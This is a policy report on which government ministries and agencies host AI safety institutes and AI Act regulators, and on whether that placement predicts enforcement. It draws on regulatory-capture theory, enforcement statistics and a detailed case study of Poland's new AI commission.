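# Which ministry should oversee AI safety, and does the choice predict enforcement?

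## What placement means and how enforcement can be measured

AI oversight is the work a state does to find out what AI systems can do, set rules for the companies that build and sell them, and act when a company breaks those rules. Governments have assigned parts of this work to digital, science, industry and security ministries, to the offices of presidents and prime ministers, and to separate agencies. People argue about the choice because they expect it to affect enforcement. Many assume, for example, that a body inside an industry ministry will be lenient with the industry. Most AI bodies are only a few years old, so most of the evidence on whether this is true comes from older regulators of privacy, computer security and physical safety.

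### Testing, writing rules and punishing

A government has to decide who will write the rules for AI, test models and punish breaches. It may give each job to a different body, with a ministry drafting the rules, a laboratory testing the models and a separate regulator issuing fines.

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to punish. Several now use other names. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. They do research, help to develop standards and work with other governments. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both evaluates models and regulates. Alongside it, national market surveillance authorities enforce the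 EU AI Act on AI systems sold or used in their countries.

An institute that cannot fine anyone will score zero on fines however good its work is, so fines are a poor basis for comparing it with a privacy regulator. It is fairer to ask whether the institute sees models before release and whether it publishes results that companies dislike. One can also ask whether anybody with legal power acts on those results, though that is mostly outside the institute's control. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts worry the institutes' close working relationship with industry could affect their impartiality. The worry is reasonable, because a tester that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to keep the company friendly that a regulator with the power to demand documents lacks.

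### The parts of placement

A body's placement consists of its host ministry, its distance from the minister, and who controls its head and budget. The host ministry is the ministry or central office that the body belongs to or answers to. Two bodies with the same host can have very different protection, so identifying the host is not enough. Anyone with the founding documents can check the following.

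| Part of placement | What to look up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Host's mission | The stated duties of the host ministry | From protecting the public to helping the industry grow |
| Distance from the minister | Who signs decisions, and who can overturn them | Unit inside the ministry; agency attached to it; independent commission |
| Legal basis | The text that created the body | Ministerial announcement; decree or executive order; act of parliament |
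| The head | Who appoints, for how long, and on what grounds the head can lose the job | Serves at the minister's pleasure; long fixed term with removal only for good cause |
| Money | Who pays, and who sets the total | Yearly government grant; fees from the regulated firms; a reserved source of income |

The labels governments use are less reliable than these details. In *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on regulatory design, Carrigan and Poole (2015) cite a study of American agencies that found no feature shared by all those labelled "independent", not even protection of the head from dismissal. Carrigan and Poole treat independence as a matter of degree.

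An agency's funding needs to be checked separately from its other legal protections. According to Carrigan and Poole, many researchers regard a regulator's own income as its most important protection, because a legislature can withhold money from an agency whose head it cannot remove. But agencies that are well protected in other ways do not reliably have protected funding. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, built an index of legal independence from 22 items and estimated how well each one separates strongly protected agencies from weakly protected ones. The rule on whether the head may hold other public offices had a weight of 1.52, compared with 0.13 for the source of funding and 0.16 for control of the budget. An agency can therefore have a well-protected head and a budget that ministers control, and an observer who looks only at the head will misjudge it. The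 weights do not measure how much each protection matters in practice.

A promotional mandate is a duty to help an industry grow, and either the regulator or its host ministry may hold it. Christopher Carrigan uses the term multiple-purpose regulator for an agency that runs both regulatory and non-regulatory programmes, such as a petroleum board that leases seabed to oil companies and also regulates their drilling. Carrigan and Poole point out that nearly every ministry has some mission that competes with regulation, and the number of missions tends to shrink from ministry to agency to division. Anyone claiming that "the regulator has a promotional mandate" therefore has to specify the level.

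Formal independence is legal protection from ministers, such as fixed terms and a separate budget. Actual independence is how free a regulator is from ministers and firms in its daily decisions. Statutes don't show actual independence, so researchers use proxies. Hanretty and Koop traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 West European regulators. For each agency, they calculated how often a new chief arrived within six months of a change of government and how fast chiefs turned over in general. They acknowledge that a chief who always obeys the minister also keeps the job, but reply that very long-serving chiefs were rare and that the biographies of those few do not suggest obedience. Their measure also covers only independence from politicians, so it could miss an agency's closeness to the firms it regulates.

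Researchers disagree about how closely regulators' independence in practice matches their independence in law. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) present a comparison of 16 regulators in which the two are barely related. Germany's financial regulator looked more independent in practice than in law, while Sweden's looked less so. Hanretty and Koop, using a larger sample, found that legal protection raises actual independence, but only modestly and much less than the general strength of a country's rule of law does. Under either result, the statute alone is a poor guide to how a regulator will behave.

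Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. It is one of several explanations for weak enforcement. An authority with eight investigators and no right to demand documents will look lenient whether or not it is captured. Independence from ministers does not reliably prevent capture. Carrigan and Poole note that it may expose an agency to the industry, but may also shield the agency where the industry has captured the politicians.

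### Measures of enforcement, and how they mislead

Enforcement vigour is how readily a body investigates, orders changes and punishes, relative to the breaches and firms within its remit. It is hard to measure because nobody has a count of the breaches, so researchers rely on what authorities report. The EU's data-protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law, are good examples of the problems this causes because they all apply the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

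The number of investigations per complaint depends on how many people complain, which an authority hardly controls. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45 per cent in one year, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). If the DPC had opened the same number of investigations as in 2024, its rate would have dropped by almost a third with no change in its behaviour. Opening an investigation also takes little effort, and more investigations do not always lead to more cases. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, formal orders of investigation more than doubled after 2009, but Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, found no such growth in the cases it brought.

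The share of cases that end in a sanction adjusts for caseload, but authorities may differ in what they register as a case. The privacy campaign group noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated that 1.3 per cent of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, ranging from 0.03 per cent in the Netherlands to 6.84 per cent in Slovakia. Cases also take years. The EDPB (2026), the board in which these authorities coordinate, recorded 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final decisions in 2025, a decision rate of 138 per cent, presumably because many of the decisions belong to older cases. Settlements make the share harder still to interpret. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association* reports a finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 83 per cent of cross-border complaints to the DPC ended in "amicable resolution". Such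 a complaint can count as closed without a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

Fine totals get the most attention and are probably the worst of the common measures. They depend on the size of the firms fined, and one case can make up most of the total. The DPC imposed €530.77 million in fines in 2025, of which €530 million fell on TikTok. The other three fines, on a university, an education board and a government department, totalled €773,000. Totals also include fines that have not been collected. By April 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.04 billion since the GDPR took effect and collected about €20 million, or half of one per cent, according to its *Fines* page. Most of the collected money came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. Irish law makes a fine payable only after a court confirms it, and most of the large ones are under appeal.

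Counting orders and enforcement actions avoids the problem of firm size and captures remedies that can hurt a company more than a fine, such as an order to stop using data or to withdraw a product. But a count gives such an order the same weight as an instruction to correct a form, and agencies can count the same misconduct twice. The SEC reported a record 755 enforcement actions in fiscal 2014. Velikonja found that 254 of them were follow-on cases, usually a second or third proceeding against someone the agency had already sued or a court had already convicted, and another 112 concerned late paperwork, which leaves 389. Once she removed the repeats, the apparent growth in enforcement between 2002 and 2014 disappeared. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later recommended that the SEC document how it compiles and verifies these statistics, and the SEC agreed.

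Published findings are the only measure that also applies to a body without the power to punish. They include only what the body chooses to release or a company lets it release. A tester that gets a flaw fixed quietly before launch may have no published finding to count.

Measuring enforcement by any of these numbers can change how agencies enforce the law. Congress looks at the SEC's enforcement totals when it sets the agency's budget, and Velikonja argues that this rewards easy cases over serious ones. Her data show a shift towards violations that require no proof of intent.

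### An invented example

Suppose two countries have the same privacy law. Authority A oversees several global technology companies, and Authority B oversees none. In one year, A imposes a €400 million fine on a company with a turnover of €80 billion and fines four medium-sized firms €1 million each. B imposes 80 fines of €50,000 on firms with a turnover of about €5 million each. Suppose also that both countries have one serious breach for every ten complaints, and that every fine punishes one of those breaches.

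| | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious breaches | 1,000 | 200 |
| Investigations | 100 | 200 |
| Fines | 5 | 80 |
| Total fines | €404 million | €4 million |
| Investigations per 100 complaints | 1 | 10 |
| Serious breaches that led to a fine | 0.5% | 40% |
| Fine as a share of turnover | 0.5% | 1% |

A's total is about a hundred times B's, but B enforces more vigorously on every relative measure. This conclusion depends on the row for serious breaches, which can be filled in only because the example is invented.

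The real figures for 2025 show the same pattern but lack that row. Ireland imposed four fines worth nearly €531 million and Slovakia imposed 542 worth €468,953, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. The average Slovak fine was therefore about €865. We can't tell from these totals whether Slovakia has the more active authority or punishes many small lapses that Ireland handles with a letter.

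### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare bodies with the same job and the same legal powers, count each matter once, and use several measures, including some that adjust for caseload and firm size. It would also allow for the delay between opening an inquiry and imposing a fine. The DPC fined the University of Limerick in December 2025 after an inquiry that, judging by its reference number, dates from 2019, so a reform of the DPC in 2024 would have had little to do with the decision to open it.

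Even perfect measurement would leave the harder selection problem, because governments choose placement for reasons that may also shape enforcement. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, explains independence partly by governments' wish to make their promises credible and partly by their fear that successors will undo their policies. A government that wants weak enforcement can likewise place oversight in a body that is short of staff and close to a friendly minister. Weak placement and weak enforcement would then appear together because the same intention produced both. Research on central banks met this problem early. Countries with independent central banks tend to have low inflation, but Carrigan and Poole cite work showing that the low inflation often came first.

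Other things tend to change along with placement. A government that creates a new agency after a scandal usually gives it new powers and more money in the same law, and any of the three could explain a rise in fines. Across countries the list of confounding factors is longer:

- legal powers, including the maximum fine and the right to demand documents
- budget and number of staff
- the number of large firms with headquarters in the country
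- the strength of the courts and the rule of law
- regulatory style: CMS, a law firm that analyses GDPR fines, notes that Sweden's authority leans towards consultation, reprimands and warnings before it fines

None of these is a full explanation either. noyb found that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 per cent in four years without a significant increase in fines.

The best evidence on whether placement affects enforcement comes from cases in which placement changes and little else does, or in which many differently placed authorities enforce one law against similar firms. Both are rare. This matters less for forecasting how a new AI regulator will behave, because the choice of ministry reveals what the government intended and so can be a clue even if placement itself has no effect. A legislator who proposes to move the regulator to another ministry needs to know that placement affects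 enforcement, and a correlation between placement and fines does not establish that.

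## Where governments have put AI safety functions

The first three AI safety institutes did much the same work but were placed in different parts of government. Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States announced its own. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that all three centred on safety evaluations, which test what an advanced model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, and that the British example heavily influenced the other two. Britain put its institute in the ministry for science, innovation and technology. The United States and Japan also chose parts of the state that already dealt with technology, respectively the Commerce Department's standards laboratory and a software agency under the industry ministry.

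By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, adding the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. The known budgets were modest: about £100 million until 2030 in Britain, $10 million for 2024/2025 in the United States, €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office and C$50 million in Canada. Araujo and colleagues also suggested that France might lead a second wave of institutes that would give innovation as much weight as safety. Several later launches fit that forecast.

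### Fifteen jurisdictions compared

Governments rename and move these bodies often. The Polish row in the table below is current to November 2026. The other rows describe each body as of the latest official step listed, and some bodies may have changed since.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Host (type) | Legal basis | Powers over companies | Does the host promote industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (science, digital) | Ministerial announcement, 2023; renamed February 2025 | None; tests by agreement | Yes |
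| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department (industry) | Departmental announcement, 2023; renamed June 2025 | None of its own | Yes |
| EU | AI Office | European Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT (digital) | Commission decision, January 2024; AI Act, 2024 | Information demands, model evaluations, fines through the Commission | Yes |
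| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the industry ministry (industry) | Government decision, February 2024 | None | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | State research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT (science) | Launch, November 2024; AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Institute: none. Ministry: investigations and fines | Yes |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, designated as the AI safety institute | University centre backed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (digital) | Designation, May 2024 | None | Yes; the authority also regulates the sector |
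| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (digital) | Ministerial announcement, January 2025 | None | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (industry) | Budget and ministerial announcement, 2024 | None | Yes |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources (industry) | Ministerial announcement, November 2025 | None | Yes |
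| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Communist Party's central cyberspace commission (centre of government) | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Registration of services, orders to correct or suspend them | Partly; the measures also call for support of innovation |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | General secretariat for defence and national security, jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (security) | Government announcement, January 2025 | None | Secretariat: no. Directorate: yes |
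| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Economy ministry's portfolio (separate agency) | Draft implementing law, 2025–26 | Planned: inspections and fines under the AI Act | Yes |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Prime minister's office (security, centre of government) | Law 132, September 2025 | Inspections and sanctions under the AI Act | Not as its main task |
| Spain | AESIA, the AI supervisory agency | Attached to the digital ministry (separate agency) | Royal decree, August 2023 | Supervision and sanctions under the AI Act | Yes |
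| Poland | KRiBSI, the Commission for the Development and Safety of AI | Commission with its staff in the digital ministry (digital) | Act of 3 July 2026 | Inspections, orders, fines, binding opinions | Yes; so does the commission itself |

In twelve of the fifteen rows, the host has a clear duty to help technology firms or the wider economy grow, as does one of the two hosts of France's institute. Because nearly every host has this promotional mandate, comparing AI bodies can reveal little about whether it weakens enforcement. The few exceptions (China, Italy and France's other host) also differ from the rest in many other ways.

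Legal basis varies more, and it is related to what the body does. The bodies in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada, Australia and France are based on an announcement, a budget or a designation, and none of the eight can punish a company. A body that issues fines needs a statute, because a court would otherwise strike the fines down. But a minister can open a laboratory with a press release, and can close it or change its mission just as easily, as the British and American renamings suggest.

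The types of host are rough labels, so a researcher would learn little by coding both Britain's and South Korea's ministries as "science ministries". Britain's also covers digital policy and economic growth, and South Korea's also covers telecommunications.

### The reasons governments gave

Canada put its AI safety institute in its industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which launched it in November 2024. The institute's C$50 million came from a C$2.4 billion AI package in that year's budget, and most of the package was for computing power. The government presented safety research as a way to build the trust people and firms need before they adopt AI. On that view, promoting AI does not conflict with studying its dangers. The government planned to use existing research organisations, including the National Research Council. The same ministry had also drafted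 an AI law under which one of its officials would have become the AI and data commissioner, but the bill died in January 2025.

Japan's industry ministry supervises the agency that houses the country's AI safety institute, and that agency already worked on software security. Araujo and colleagues instead place the institute under the Cabinet Office's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Both descriptions are defensible, because the Cabinet Office coordinates the policy and the industry ministry's agency supplies the secretariat. About ten ministries and agencies take part.

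India placed its AI safety institute under its digital ministry. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a roughly $1.25 billion programme that also funds computing power, start-ups and Indian models. When the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute in January 2025, he described a network in which universities and other institutions would do the research, with tools suited to India's languages and social conditions. Araujo and colleagues had already noticed that Indian discussions acknowledged safety but centred on what AI could do for health, education and agriculture. The ministry's November 2025 guidelines favoured using existing laws over passing a new AI statute, so the institute has no dedicated regulator to report to.

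South Korea put its AI safety institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. At the launch in November 2024, the safety institute's leaders stressed that it would not regulate anyone and would help Korean companies remove risks that could keep them out of foreign markets. Since January 2026 the same ministry has also been responsible for the AI Basic Act and can fine companies up to 30 million won, around $20,000, although the government promised to hold back fines for at least a year. The ministry therefore plans the industry's growth, funds its research, oversees the safety institute and can fine companies. If promotional mandates weaken enforcement, one would expect to see it in South Korea, but the low maximum fine and the grace period would keep penalties small whichever ministry was in charge.

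France gave a security body the lead. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues still described a French "AI Evaluation Center" distinguished by its attention to innovation. In January 2025 the government announced INESIA. The general secretariat for defence and national security steers it on the prime minister's behalf, together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. Its stated tasks include analysing risks to national security, supporting regulators and testing how reliable models are. INESIA has no legal personality and links the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and two other technical bodies, so the government could start it quickly without a budget line for a new agency. Italy also chose a security body, its cybersecurity agency, but gave it the power to enforce the AI Act. The Italian data-protection authority had asked for that role, but the government preferred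 agencies that answered to the prime minister's office.

Spain created a separate agency, AESIA, before EU law required one. The royal decree that set it up dates from August 2023, a year before the AI Act took effect, and the government advertised it as the first agency of its kind in the EU. AESIA has its own legal personality but remains attached to the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Its mission goes beyond the Act to coordinating the ethical and safe use of AI in general, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a study by the Berlin policy institute interface. AESIA had about 30 staff in mid-2025.

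These governments cited existing expertise, public trust, national security and the wish to move early when choosing a host. None seems to have argued that its host would enforce rules more strictly than another. Placement may still affect enforcement, but the absence of this argument makes it less likely that governments chose hosts with that effect in mind, except perhaps in Italy, where the choice between an independent authority and a government agency was openly disputed.

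### How EU states divided the AI Act

The AI Act requires every EU state to fill the same roles, which makes it the closest thing to a common starting point. Each state needs market surveillance authorities and a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that audit high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build other products. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but could choose what kind of body each would be.

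In early 2026, half a year after the deadline, only nine of the 27 states had officially done so. interface, which used tracking data from an association of privacy professionals, found ten more with a draft law or proposal and eight with no confirmed plan. Among the nineteen states with a model on paper, seventeen divided market surveillance among several existing regulators:

| State | Market surveillance authorities, designated or proposed |
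|---|---|
| France | 14 |
| Ireland, Latvia | 13 each |
| Sweden | 11 |
| Spain | 7 |
| Germany, Hungary | 2 each |
| Lithuania, Poland | 1 each |

Lithuania gave the whole job to its communications regulator. Poland was the only state to give it to a single new body.

The number of authorities is a poor guide to how a state will enforce the Act, because a central bank that checks a few credit-scoring systems counts as much as the main regulator. The count also does not distinguish an independent data-protection authority from a unit inside a ministry, although that difference is the most relevant to placement.

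A country can divide AI oversight among several bodies. In France, a security secretariat and the economy ministry direct AI testing, while 14 other bodies are to police the market. Italy split responsibility for the AI Act between its cybersecurity agency and a digital agency that also promotes the use of AI. Ireland was to set up a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate and advise its 13 regulators and to run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision. The office would have no market surveillance powers.

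Even a single product can fall under two regulators. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's general-purpose model, the national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The Act requires them to cooperate, but interface found no clear guidance on how they would run a joint investigation. If neither acted against the tool, it would be hard to tell which regulator's place in government had contributed to the failure.

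The question "where does France put AI safety?" has no single answer. A comparison of countries has to start from one function, such as handling complaints about high-risk systems. In many states, the body that will handle those complaints did not formally exist in early 2026.

### Poland: an independent agency that became too expensive

Poland has the best-documented dispute over placement, because the host institution changed between drafts of its law. The digital ministry's initial plan, proposed in September 2025, was a commission, KRiBSI, with a separate bureau to do the daily work. The bureau would have had 100 staff by 2027, and the plan would have cost 448 million zloty (about €105 million) over ten years. According to interface, which traces the ministry's reasoning through the drafts, the ministry argued that the AI Act requires authorities to act independently and that Poland has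 so few AI specialists that several regulators would end up competing for the same people.

The finance ministry objected to the cost, said the AI Act did not oblige Poland to create a new central body, and recommended giving the work to a unit within the digital ministry. It later proposed housing the commission in the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then sent two versions of the bill to the cabinet's standing committee, one with an independent bureau and one in which the digital ministry would provide the staff. The committee approved the cheaper version on 12 February 2026, with a ten-year cost of about 278 million zloty and 70 expert posts by 2027.

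The bill lost another protection at about the same time. The January draft gave the commission's chair sole authority over personnel matters in the ministry unit that would serve the commission. By late February, the bill gave that authority to the ministry's director general, who only had to cooperate with the chair.

Poland probably rejected a separate agency, the most independent design, because of cost. But cost does not explain why the staff went to the digital ministry, because the finance ministry considered the telecoms regulator a cheap option too. Choosing it would have placed the staff in an existing regulator instead of a ministry. The digital ministry wrote both versions that reached the committee, and neither used the telecoms regulator, so the ministry's own preference plausibly decided where the staff went. The ministries do not appear to have weighed evidence on which host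 enforces better.

Parliament kept the compromise in Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the official text of the law, which gives the commission's chair strong protection. The Sejm, the lower house, appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate. Parliament can dismiss the chair early only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules, and these do not include making an unpopular decision. The chair does not control the commission's vote, because four of its seven members come from the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. Ministers' representatives may attend meetings but cannot vote. The data-protection authority has no seat, although the commission must cooperate with it.

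The commission has much less control over its staff and money. The digital ministry provides its office and employs the people who carry out most of its work. They may inspect companies on the commission's behalf, but only the commission can decide whether a company broke the law. The statute declares these ministry employees independent while they act for the commission, but the chair's only listed role towards the ministry's director general is to cooperate. If the chair leaves early, the digital minister chooses which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor.

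The law also caps the commission's spending each year, at 9.3 million zloty in 2026 and 23.7 million in 2027. The caps total about 248 million over ten years. The ten-year total is 45 per cent less than in the September 2025 plan, though the two may not cover exactly the same years and costs. The digital minister monitors the spending, and the chair has to cut costs if the commission is about to exceed the cap. Fines go to the state budget, so the commission has no financial incentive to punish more firms, but its only income is what the government grants.

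KRiBSI's seventy specialists would be more than twice AESIA's staff in 2025 and more than half that of the EU's AI Office, which had just over 125 people for all its work, including policy and research. But KRiBSI has to cover every sector of the Polish market, from hospitals to banks, whereas seven bodies share that job in Spain.

In Poland, both the regulator and the ministry have a mandate to promote AI. Three of the commission's seventeen statutory tasks are explicitly about supporting innovation, competitiveness or the development of AI, and the same law allows the digital minister to finance AI research and development programmes. Canada's ministry also has a promotional mandate, but Canada's institute has no enforcement role that the mandate could weaken.

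If the budget leaves the commission understaffed, one provision could lead it to approve doubtful readings of the law because nobody answered in time. For a fee of 150 zloty, about €35, a company can ask the commission how the AI Act applies to its product. The commission has 30 days to reply, or 60 if the case is especially complicated. If it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation legally counts as the commission's opinion. That opinion binds the commission, and a company cannot suffer for following it. The commission can correct a mistaken opinion later, unless the consequences are irreversible.

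The appointment of the first chair raised the question of independence again. In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska and 21 other organisations called on the speakers of both houses to publish the candidates' names and hold a public hearing. Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, reported that the day after the appeal there was still only one candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry. The Senate held a hearing on 15 September, where civil society groups asked her about the new regulator's independence.

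Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026), a newspaper report on the vote, describes Krzypkowska's career in AI development. She had run the ministry's research and innovation department, where she was responsible for a Polish language model and two publicly backed AI computing centres, and had co-written the national AI development policy. Before that she worked at Microsoft. The Sejm approved her as chair by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions. The law requires the chair to have a substantial record in AI and at least three years in management at organisations working in computing, so most eligible candidates were bound to come from the ministry, universities or industry. Her background shows both closeness to the ministry's programme of promoting AI and the technical knowledge the job needs, but not which will matter more in a difficult case.

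Her plans included both parts of the mandate. At the hearing, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), she called regulatory sandboxes a priority and presented the commission mainly as a body that would help companies apply the law safely, with less emphasis on punishment. But she also said the first inspections would target systems that assess employees' emotions at work and apps that produce fake nude images or sexual images of children. The AI Act bans or was about to ban these practices, so these cases are legally easier than deciding, for example, whether a bank's credit model is accurate enough.

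Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that Krzypkowska was in office and complaints were arriving by the end of September. The rules on inspections took effect on 28 October. By early November, KRiBSI's website had news of a first meeting and online services, and a call for members of its advisory council. The deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, had told Rzeczpospolita in July that recruitment would continue through the commission's first months (*Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm*, 2026).

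Poland's documents are unusually complete, but they leave open how the regulator will behave. The chair could use her secure term to pursue large firms, with the ministry's employees investigating whatever she asks. Or the employees could avoid cases that would embarrass the ministry, without the commission ever learning what they left out. Only a record of the regulator's conduct will show which happens. The chair must report to the Sejm on inspections and decisions by 31 March each year, but a report on 2026 could cover only about two months of inspections.

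## Theories of why placement should matter, and why it may not

Poland's AI regulator depends on investigators who work for a ministry that promotes AI. No rule requires them to be lenient, so if the arrangement weakens enforcement, it must be through someone's incentives. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have described how firms win over a regulator, how officials come to neglect work that nobody measures, and how politicians steer agencies through appointments and budgets. Moving the regulator to another ministry would help with only some of these problems.

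### Influence by industry

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), listed what an industry can gain from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products and fixed prices. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Readers now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase.

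Stigler explained why an industry tends to win even though the public has more votes. A policy may cost each voter a few dollars, too little for most of them to study it. The firms that gain have every reason to study it, and they can offer a political party the votes and money it needs. American oil import quotas raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year, and Stigler thought informed voters would have rejected them. But a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gains ten organised opponents, and few voters will reward the refusal.

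Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Limits tended to be stricter in states with short rail hauls, where trucks threatened railways more, and looser in states with many farm trucks. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so the public's interest in its highways seems to have influenced the limits too. A second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave results that Stigler called "not robust". Neither test compared regulators in different parts of government. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

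A captured regulator can still be strict. The industries Stigler described wanted protection from competitors, and strict rules can provide that. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, in which a rule can improve safety on balance and still favour large firms. Large drug companies can afford American testing requirements more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 banking reforms drove many small banks out of business. An AI regulator that served the largest developers might therefore fine many newcomers and appear active in enforcement statistics.

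In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), law professor Rachel Barkow explained how industry pressure reaches an agency. Firms can afford to watch every decision and challenge the ones they dislike, which gives an agency that wants to avoid lawsuits a reason to cooperate. Firms also lobby the legislators who oversee the agency. Officials who hope for a later job in the industry may hesitate to anger it.

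A mandate to promote the industry adds to this pressure because it makes helping firms part of the agency's job. An official who delays an inspection to help a product launch can truthfully say that helping launches is a duty. Barkow warns that an agency that must serve both an industry and the public is likely to give short-term economic effects more weight than long-term harms, which are harder to assess.

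When only the host holds the mandate, it needs some way to impose its priorities on the regulator, most directly through a veto. Barkow argues that if a politically controlled department can veto a protected agency's policies, the agency's other protections become meaningless. Even a duty to consult the department can weaken the agency, because the department can alert interest groups early enough for them to organise against a decision. A host without a veto, control of the regulator's staff or money, or early notice of its decisions would have little influence, whatever the host's mission.

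### Neglect of work that nobody measures

Enforcement can also suffer when no firm has influenced anyone. The argument comes from a model of employment by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect signals of the result. The worker's payoff is

α·μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here t is the effort on each task, μ(t) the expected signals, α the reward attached to each signal, β a fixed wage and C(t) the cost of the effort. The last term is the cost of risk, where r is how much the worker dislikes uncertain pay and Σ is how noisy the signals are. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a higher reward for one draws effort away from the others.

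In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores drills the basic skills that the test covers and spends less time on curiosity or creative thinking. A fixed wage can then be the better contract. Another solution is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. This is the theoretical case for separating promotion from enforcement, and it applies even if nobody is corrupt or biased.

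Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the model to government agencies. Civil servants rarely earn bonuses for each case, but legislators can cut an agency's budget or call its head to an unpleasant hearing, and a president can dismiss appointees. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and that conflicts with an easily measured one. His main example is the US Forest Service, which had to produce timber as well as conserve forests. He expects this neglect even if the agency wants exactly what the legislature wants, because the legislature cannot be sure of that and judges the agency by what it can count.

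An industry ministry can count the start-ups it funds and the investment it attracts, but an inspection that prevents an AI system from harming people may leave nothing to count. Officials who care equally about promoting industry and preventing harm would still find it safer for their careers to work on promotion. But enforcement also produces numbers, such as fines. If parliament counts them, even a regulator with no mandate to promote industry may pursue easy cases, as Velikonja argued about the SEC, and neglect difficult investigations.

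Even an agency that only regulates has more than one goal. Biber notes that the American drug regulator must keep unsafe drugs off the market and review new ones promptly. An AI regulator that approved products would face the same conflict, and companies would notice a late approval sooner than the public would notice a careless one.

### An illustration with 100 hours

A small model with invented numbers shows how much a host's priorities could matter. An official has 100 hours to divide between promotion, p, and enforcement, e. The host judges the official by the score

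w√p + (1 − w)√e

where w is the weight the host gives to promotion. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before, so it pays to do some of both. At the best split, one more hour would add the same amount to the score on either task, which requires w/(2√p) = (1 − w)/(2√e). Enforcement's share of the time is then

(1 − w)² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Suppose a new law requires at least 40 hours of enforcement.

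| Weight on promotion (w) | Enforcement hours, no minimum | Enforcement hours, legal minimum of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 40 |

Shifting the host's priorities from w = 0.5 to 0.6 cuts enforcement by almost two-fifths if there is no minimum. The minimum shrinks the gap between a neutral host and a strongly promotional one from 40 hours to 10, because the host's priorities stop affecting the hours once w exceeds about 0.55. If real agencies behave like this official, a legislator who cannot move the regulator could get much of the benefit of moving it by writing firm duties into the law, such as an obligation to decide every complaint by a deadline.

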